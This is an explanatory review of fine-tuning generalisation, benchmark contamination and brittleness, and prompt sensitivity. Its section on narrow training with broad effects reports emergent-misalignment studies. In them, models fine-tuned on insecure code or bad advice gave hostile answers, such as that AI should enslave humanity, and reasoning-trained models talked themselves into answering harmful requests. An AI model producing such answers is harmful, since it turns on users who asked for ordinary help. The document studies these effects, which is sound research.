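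Weight decay, which continually pulls the weights towards zero, also helped. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), researchers pretrained nine models with different settings and fine-tuned each on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay in pretraining led to better results after fine-tuning. The model with the lowest pretraining loss was not always the best after fine-tuning, so a developer who chooses a base model by that loss may choose the wrong one.

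### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on reference answers, and each update makes the tokens of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them (often by running tests, if the answer is code), and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) summarised their comparison of the two methods in the title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

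One of their tasks is a card game in which the player has to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. With a king, a 7, a 5 and a 4, a solution is

$$(7 - 5) \times 10 + 4 = 24.$$

At test time the prompt set the jack to 11, the queen to 12 and the king to 13. The old formula now gives 30, and the player needs a new one, such as $(13 - 5) \times (7 - 4)$. In the other task, following directions through city streets, the model trained with compass directions as its possible moves and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Chu and colleagues also changed the images, training the model on black cards and testing it on red ones, or training it in New York and testing it in other cities.

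The experiments used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning. In the tests of new rules, both then used the same amount of computing power.

| What changed in the test | Starting checkpoint | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
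| Card values, in images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning did better every time, but the card results are weaker than the title suggests. When the cards were presented as text with new values, the model still failed on 85% of hands. Much of the gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the scoring program. On new card values, reinforcement learning added about half a percentage point with one check per problem, compared with six points with ten checks. Reinforcement learning also failed completely without prior supervised fine-tuning, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers that the program could not score.

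"Memorizes" is questionable too. A model that fails under a new rule may have learned to play the game but ignore the sentence that states the rule, without storing particular hands of cards. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by giving the model prompts with the new rule but scoring its answers by the old one. A Llama model trained only on final answers solved 71% of hands under the training rule and none when the prompt said that face cards count as 5. When its answers to the new-rule prompts were scored by the old rule, 68% were correct.

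Every training example had contained the same instructions, so the model could ignore them without making errors in training. Lin and colleagues removed this shortcut by varying the value of the face cards from example to example and stating it in the prompt. Separately, they added worked reasoning to the training answers. The Llama model solved the following shares of hands:

| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
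|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts effectively resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported, but on the card values Chu and colleagues used (11, 12 and 13), varied rules alone reached only 6%. Solving most of those hands required worked reasoning. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, varied names for the moves let the model follow unfamiliar names, while worked reasoning helped more with extra boxes.

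This is good evidence that the training data caused much of the failure, but weaker evidence that supervised fine-tuning is as good as reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues also used the test scores to choose which checkpoint to report, picking the one with the best average. Their reinforcement-learning baseline was sometimes poor, and the Llama version solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

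### The effect of when training stops

A comparison between two finished models can also mislead because accuracy on shifted tasks rises and falls during training. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the card experiment and tested many checkpoints. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell, while the loss on held-out hands under the old rule kept improving. In the terms of the first section, the extrapolation gap widened while the generalisation gap looked fine, so a developer who watched only the held-out loss would miss the decline.

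Reinforcement learning then recovered much of the lost accuracy but rarely exceeded the early peak. Jin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to hands with several solutions. Supervised fine-tuning makes a correct formula less probable if it differs from the reference answer, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any correct formula. The early peak has limited practical use because finding it requires testing on the shifted task.

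Recovery also depended on the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began. In the main experiment by Jin and colleagues, it helped only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200 steps, when the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of familiar hands. If nearly every attempt fails or succeeds, the scores give little information about what to change. Chu and colleagues also could not rescue a model after excessive supervised fine-tuning, and *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports the same for a variant of the card game. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) confirms that too little supervised fine-tuning is a problem, but its models could still benefit from reinforcement learning after fitting the fine-tuning data closely. The upper limit on supervised fine-tuning may therefore apply only to some tasks.

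Ren and colleagues got different results when they trained for longer. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on about 20,000 mathematical problems with long worked solutions. After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little in other fields, and on some tests it had got worse. After eight passes, it had improved from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems. Earlier studies that stopped after a pass or two may have tested their models when performance in other fields was at its lowest.

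Repetition helped in this case, though one would expect it to encourage memorising. Eight passes over 2,500 problems led to a score of 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000 problems, with the same batch size and number of updates. Ren and colleagues saw clear signs of overfitting only when they combined sixteen passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

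Differences in what each group measured may partly explain why some results show an early peak followed by decline and others an early dip followed by recovery. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical reasoning, its average score on other tests fell from 55.3 at its best checkpoint to 51.1 at the end, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 54.6. Most of that loss came from lower scores on instruction following, truthfulness and safety, while performance on science and general knowledge fell by little more than a point. Ren and colleagues also found that safety got worse while reasoning improved, so a single average can hide changes in opposite directions.

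### Giving both methods the same amount of data

Comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also often overlook differences in the amount of data. In a typical set-up, supervised fine-tuning uses one correct solution per problem, while reinforcement learning uses eight attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) equalised the amount of data in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical problems and tested it on twelve other tasks, including science, planning and languages. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

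Supervised fine-tuning on about 15,000 solutions did worse than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 solutions, matching the number of correct attempts in reinforcement learning, came close. Adding about 98,000 attempts that had ended in wrong answers made the two methods perform equally well. Hou and colleagues suggest that failed attempts still contain useful intermediate steps. Fine-tuning on the best mixture of answer sources did better than reinforcement learning.

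The winning mixture took 90% of its answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning can succeed without reinforcement learning. Some of the scores also look suspiciously low. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test usually with ten options, guessing would give about 10%, but the untrained model got 9.2% and one fine-tuned model got 1.1%. The scoring program probably failed to recognise many answers, so part of the measured "generalisation" may come from changes in answer format.

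### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

The fine-tuned models discussed so far had to learn a skill. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) instead tested what Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could infer from invented facts, giving it the same facts either through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

The simplest inference is to reverse a relation. Suppose the training text contains "femp are more dangerous than glon", where femp and glon are made-up things. Anyone who understands this sentence can choose correctly between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Fine-tuning on it makes "glon" more probable after "femp are more dangerous than", but doesn't directly train the model on a sentence that begins with "glon". If the original sentence is in the prompt instead,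 the model can use both names while it evaluates the two options.

The contrast was greatest with descriptions of fictional celebrities from an earlier study of this problem. For one group of celebrities, the fine-tuning data gave the name before the description, such as "Daphne Barrington" followed by the title of a film she directed. The test gave the description and asked the model to pick the name from four options. The model answered almost every question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model scored at about chance, so it had not already learned the answers in pretraining.

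Fine-tuning did worse than guessing because the model always chose a name that had followed a description in training, whatever the description in the question. These names came from a second group of celebrities in the data, whose names appeared both before and after their descriptions. The model had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence, but had not connected the first group's names to their descriptions in both directions.

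The difference was smaller with other data. Lampinen and colleagues built a network of 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense and wrote 2,200 short documents about it. Here fine-tuning alone scored above chance on reversed relations. Related facts may have offered another route to the answer. For example, data that includes "birds include eagles" may also include "eagles have wings", which also connects eagles to birds. When the documents contained only one fact about a category, both methods did poorly at inferring the rest.

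Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two methods. They put the training data in a model's prompt, had the model write out what followed from it, including the reversed statements, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often worked better than putting the original facts in the prompt. The inferences added no new information, but the model no longer had to derive them when answering.

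The experiments used one model, and nonsense words may have made the prompts harder to use. They also used collections of facts small enough that all of them, or at least a large sample, fit in a prompt. Within those limits, the comparison is unusually clean because the facts are invented and both methods use the same ones. It shows that a model that fails to make an inference after fine-tuning may still be able to make it.

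### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread much further than intended. Betley and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the training set as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an insecure answer.

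The model learned the task and wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, according to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia (2026). It also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile to people, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

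*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two of their controls that help to explain the effect. It did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or when it contained insecure code that someone had requested for educational purposes. Training on flawed code is therefore not enough to cause the effect. It seems to depend on the answers harming a user who asked for ordinary help, a pattern that also fits bad medical advice or a hostile remark.

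Replications support this reading. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and several other subjects. All these datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code, though the researchers attributed this to how they had generated the advice. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

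*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained on narrow medical, financial or sports data. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside those fields eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned. Most answers were still acceptable, so the original behaviour had weakened but not disappeared.

Researchers disagree about how to explain the spread. Some have found internal features that correspond to a "misaligned persona" and can increase or reduce the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations treat the model too much like a person and depend heavily on particular datasets. It proposes instead to study how similar the training and test material look to the model before fine-tuning.

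*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some support for that approach. Misalignment spread unevenly across questions, and the model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well with clearly less misalignment elsewhere. Pretraining thus seems to influence where a narrow lesson spreads by determining which situations a model represents similarly.

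### Which features of the data matter

Models most consistently learn narrowly when a feature stays constant in training but changes in the test. They ignored the rule of the card game when it was always the same, and they learned names only in the position where they had appeared in training. Variation helps only if it affects the right thing. Training with random names for the Sokoban moves taught the model to read the instructions, which works with any names. Training on both orders of name and description for some celebrities did not help with the others, perhaps because each pairing is a separate fact.

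Training on long worked solutions can help a model generalise more than training on varied problems. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game. The model improved from 44.1% to 53.0% on science questions and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming. Training on varied mathematical problems with brief solutions led to smaller gains, to 48.3% on science and 40.3% on programming. Training on lower-quality solutions reduced the programming score to 20.4%. Countdown has little to do with science, but its long solutions include checking results and going back after mistakes.

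Training on several solutions to one problem may help for a similar reason. Hou and colleagues used a model to label the methods in their training answers and found 138, most of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods. On tasks outside mathematics, models trained on these sets used the rare methods more often and solved more questions with them. Answers from a model similar to the one being trained worked better than answers from a stronger but less similar model, though adding a small share of the stronger model's answers improved the mixture. These results suggest that developers who fine-tune a model on pairs of buggy and fixed code may benefit more from including several different repairs of one bug than from including only one, although the experiments did not test this.

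Training that generalises broadly can spread bad behaviour as well as good. Fine-tuning on insecure code had wide effects when the code answered an ordinary request, but none when the request explained why someone wanted insecure code. Models trained to reason at length also did so in response to requests they should have refused. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, safety fell much further after training on mathematical solutions with long reasoning than on the same solutions without it. The models would reason that a harmful request might have an educational purpose, and then answer it.

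## Fresh and altered problems: what happens to benchmark scores

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, and they cannot train one copy with a benchmark and another without it, but they can change the test. Some researchers write new problems like those in a well-known benchmark. Others alter the existing problems so that a remembered answer is no longer correct.

New problems test whether a model's score carries over to questions it cannot have stored. If a model solves 85% of the public problems but only 78% of equally hard new ones, the public score overstates its ability by about 7 points. This comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard, which is difficult to arrange. Difficulty is much easier to match with altered problems, because each one can keep the solution steps of its original. Researchers can also make one change at a time to find out which changes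 matter. But an altered problem still closely resembles a public one, and a model that stored the worked solution may only need to put in the new numbers.

The score may drop because of contamination or brittleness, or because the new problems are harder, for example if they use larger numbers. These causes can act together, and the size of the drop does not show how much each contributed.

Dates can help to rule out contamination, since a model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that appeared after its training data ended, though it may have trained on something similar. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's cut-off date. The model could not have memorised that challenge, but the game is a sequel, and players had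 written about the first one for years. One win is also weak evidence of how often the model would succeed.

### One problem and four alterations

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested models on a problem about a boy called Oliver who picks kiwis. He picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The total is

$$44 + 58 + 2 \times 44 = 190.$$

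With $a$ kiwis on Friday and $b$ on Saturday, the answer is always $3a + b$. Mirzadeh and colleagues used the last alteration in the table, and the others illustrate the same kinds of change.

| Alteration | Right answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver becomes Maya, and the kiwis become lemons | 190 | None from memory, since the old answer is still right |
| 31 on Friday and 40 on Saturday | 133 | Repeating 190 |
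| Oliver then sells half of his kiwis | 95 | Leaving out the last step |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average | 190 | Subtracting 5 |

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both made the mistake in the last row. They correctly calculated 88 kiwis for Sunday but then subtracted the five small ones, which should still have counted, leaving 83 for Sunday and a total of 185. Contamination is a poor explanation for this error, because a model that remembered the answer to the original problem would have been right. The models seem instead to have followed a pattern that works for most school problems, where every number in the question is needed.

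### New school problems

The new and altered problems in this research are based on GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The GSM8K problems need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models solved over 95% of them, and many researchers suspected contamination.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a fresh set of problems called GSM1k. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of solution steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers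 were about as large as those in GSM8K.

The researchers took unusual care to match the new problems to GSM8K in difficulty. When people had to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. The researchers also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and both models scored about the same on the two sets. If the new problems had been much harder, these models should have done worse on them.

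Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did better on the old ones, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems, so an inflated score does not mean that a model has only memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which is over 25 times its size.

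To look for contamination, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The models with the highest and lowest probabilities were both versions of Mixtral-8x22b, and their drops were similar. The Llemma models assigned the questions high probabilities but had hardly any drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that it is hard to tell from a model's ordinary loss whether a passage was in its training set.

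Some of the drop may come from how developers select data and models rather than from leaked problems. They may collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or save several versions of a model and release the one that scores best on it. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k, a pattern similar to that in Kaggle contests, where entrants can fit their work to the public ranking.

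The strongest models may have had no drop because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had trained on them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the training data is secret. The researchers also promised to publish the test set by June 2025 at the latest, and after publication it would no longer be a reliably fresh test because newer models could train on it.

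### Changed names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and used them to produce 50 altered sets of the same questions, with new names and numbers. They then compared each model's score on the original questions with its scores on the altered sets. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was above the centre of the altered scores. Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to an average of 79.1%, and Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%.

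Scores stayed closer to the original when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. We would expect this from contamination, because a remembered answer is still correct after the names change but not after the numbers do. But the new numbers were also slightly larger on average, with more three-digit answers, which could have made the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested two models and found that they added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, so arithmetic mistakes probably explain little of the drop.

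A more serious objection is statistical. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering each of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a score of 85% on 100 questions is about 3.6 percentage points, so a drop of five or six points could be chance. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argued that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used the wrong test by treating the original score as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues dispute their critics' assumptions, but concede that their own results would not be statistically significant under them. The critics' test may be too strict, because the original and altered questions share templates, so some of the chance variation should cancel out. But the 21 models' results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to have easy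 numbers, every model would have done worse on the altered versions.

The variation among the altered sets is also weak evidence of unreliability. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, which Mirzadeh and colleagues consider surprising for questions with the same solution steps. But if every answer were an independent draw with a 79% chance of success, scores on fifty sets of 100 questions would typically span about 18 points. The results show that a model can solve one version of a problem and fail another, but not that its reliability is lower than its average score suggests.

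### Extra steps and irrelevant clauses

The researchers also made the problems longer. In one original, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills over $10. The call now costs

$$(10 \times 0.60 + 15 \times 0.50 + 35 \times 0.30) \times 0.75 = 18\ \text{dollars}.$$

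People would make more mistakes on this version too, so a lower score does not by itself suggest memorisation. The irrelevant clauses, like the one about small kiwis, are a better test of brittleness because they leave the calculation unchanged. The table gives average scores for several models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
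|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

o1-mini did slightly better with new names and numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues state that every model did worse. These changes made little difference to the strongest models' scores. Making the problems longer hardly affected the score of o1-preview, one of the first models trained to write out long reasoning before answering. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered every model's score in the table by at least 15 points compared with the altered problems that lacked them, which is far too much to be chance.

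Examples in the prompt did not solve the problem. In one test, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, so the model only had to follow the same steps with new numbers. Llama3-8B did no better than before, though some weaker models improved a lot. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause slightly improved its performance on problems of that length but worsened it on problems with two added clauses.

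Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally, but the results do not require so broad a conclusion. Some of the clauses are ambiguous. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60 because donations don't change the price paid, but both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. Someone who assumes the questioner mentioned the donation for a reason could do the same. The error on the kiwi problem is harder to excuse. The researchers also say that the scores of a pupil with real understanding would not vary so much when names change, but they did not test any pupils.

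### The same task under a different rule

Changed numbers leave the method intact. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules and kept the general procedure. They called the results counterfactual tasks, because each departs from an assumption that people normally make. Addition in base 9 is a simple example. It uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine, so

$$35_9 + 48_9 = 84_9.$$

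In base 9, the right-hand digits add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. The left-hand digits and the carried one make eight, so the sum is 84. In base 10, the same addition gives 83.

The researchers tested four models on 11 tasks, each in an ordinary and a changed version. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the prompt said that lists start at position 1 instead of 0. In a chess task where guessing would give 50%, it judged whether an opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy, which fell to 53.6% when knights and bishops swapped starting places.

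A model might fail these tasks because it ignores the new rule, as the models fine-tuned on a card game did when they kept counting a king as 10. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question to each task to check whether the model understood the rule. For base-9 addition, they asked for the number that follows a given one, and GPT-4 was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding the rule can explain only part of its failure at addition.

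The changed tasks may also be harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some musicians transpose a melody by first recalling it in the usual key, which takes an extra step. But difficulty alone does not explain the differences between number bases. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so these probably occur more often in the training text. Among alternative guitar tunings, GPT-4 also did best with the most common one.

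Adding 16 solved sums to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. A low score on an unfamiliar rule therefore does not prove that the model cannot use the rule. But the improvement levelled off below the 99.9% it reached in base 10 with the same number of examples, so it still depended somewhat on the familiar version.

Models that did well on the ordinary tasks also tended to do well on the changed ones. Wu and colleagues infer that the models both reason and recite, and that ordinary benchmarks are still useful for comparing models. They add that familiarity may have a larger effect than they measured, because the models had probably also trained on some text about the changed versions.

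### Alice's brother

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem so short that difficulty is unlikely to explain wrong answers. Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is $M + 1$, because Alice is also his sister.

The researchers asked GPT-4 four versions of the problem, all with small numbers, 60 times each for every style of prompt. It was almost never right when there were four sisters and one brother, but almost always right when there were four brothers and one sister. Repeating the question and taking the most common answer would not have helped with the hard versions, because that answer was wrong.

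Control problems help narrow down the cause. Models could count Alice's siblings, give the number of brothers her sister has, and work out how many girls are in the family. That last question has the same answer as the original problem, so the models could do the arithmetic and count Alice as a girl. They failed when the problem also required them to take her brother's perspective.

This is strong evidence of brittleness but little evidence for or against contamination, because the researchers were not comparing the problem with a public original. Besides their numbers, the versions differ in whether they mention brothers or sisters first, and some have only one brother. These differences should not matter to a good solver, but they make it harder to tell what caused the failures. We also can't tell from a problem with one basic structure how often such failures occur in general. Nezhurina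 and colleagues do not claim that models never reason, and found that most correct answers came with correct reasoning.

The March 2025 revision of "Alice in Wonderland" reported that o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length, still gave very uneven results on versions of the Alice problem. Together with o1-preview's results on irrelevant clauses, this suggests that reasoning training reduced the drops from new numbers and longer problems sooner than it removed errors caused by small details of the question. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well have overcome such errors. Testing them on the Alice problem or the one about Oliver's kiwis would not show whether they have, because both problems have been public since 2024 and may now be in their training data.

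### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses even less familiar problems. They are turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to try out actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. People can solve all the games without preparation.

The scoring rewards fast learning. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a level at launch was

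$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right),$$

where the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions as this player gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A very low score can therefore include levels that the model solved slowly.

At release, the best reported score was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In an April revision of its paper, ARC Prize put the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

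The difference between Astra's scores came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses what OpenAI calls compaction to summarise long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at several reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

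| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is just as clear within each row. Astra scored 34 points higher with effort set to none in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

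### What the harness changes

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised its history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

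Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so nothing it learned or memorised in training can explain the gap. The gap shows how much the score depends on the model retaining what it learns during the game. A low score in the Standard harness may mean that a model never discovered a rule, or that it did but then lost it because its notes were too brief. Writing good notes is a useful skill, and ARC Prize believes a truly general system should manage with them. But a test that requires this skill measures more than whether the model can work out an unfamiliar game.

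Some harnesses do help by supplying knowledge of the task. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness was overfitted to the familiar game, even though the model had not changed. In a response to OpenAI that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general features that every customer can use. Astra's higher score depended on such general features, so it is fair evidence that the model can learn these games when its reasoning is preserved.

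Comparisons across harnesses are still misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including TNW's own, that compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol is also not comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, because the 38.3% came from the public games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher even in the official harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for building such harnesses, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own product. If that result holds up on games that ARC Prize has not published, much of the difference between Opus 5 and Astra may also come from their set-ups.

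Neither of Astra's scores shows how unfamiliar the games were to the model. The format had been public for months, so developers could have trained models on similar puzzles without using any of the test games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Guanghan Ning checked for this in Opus 5 using Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

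The evidence of fast learning is stronger for Astra. On 96% of levels, Astra in the Provider Adapter harness needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize still does not call it a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. Astra can evidently learn new games of this kind, but the result does not establish how well it would learn a task with a vague goal or unpredictable consequences.

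## Reworded and reformatted prompts

Changing the harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A typing error, a line break or a synonym in the prompt can also change a model's score, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. It is an especially clear form of brittleness because the questions and the right answers stay the same, so larger numbers or an unfamiliar rule cannot explain a lower score.

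### How to measure prompt sensitivity

Evaluators keep the model and the task fixed and change only how the prompt presents the task. They may add spaces, replace words with synonyms, reorder the solved examples or tell the model to act as an expert. The simplest measure is the spread between the best and worst prompts:

$$\text{spread} = \text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}.$$

Suppose a model scores 80% with the original prompt and 77%, 74% and 65% with three altered ones. The spread between the highest and lowest scores is 15 points, and the average drop from the original score is 8 points. The spread depends heavily on one bad prompt and tends to grow as evaluators try more prompts, so it can only be compared fairly between models tested on the same prompts. Evaluators can also check whether the ranking of several models changes with the prompt.

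*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes two older studies that made these measures familiar. Sclar and colleagues used their method, FormatSpread, to vary only features such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found that scores differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues then tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompts changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. *POSIX* (2024) pointed out that developers at the time often released models without publishing any analysis of prompt sensitivity.

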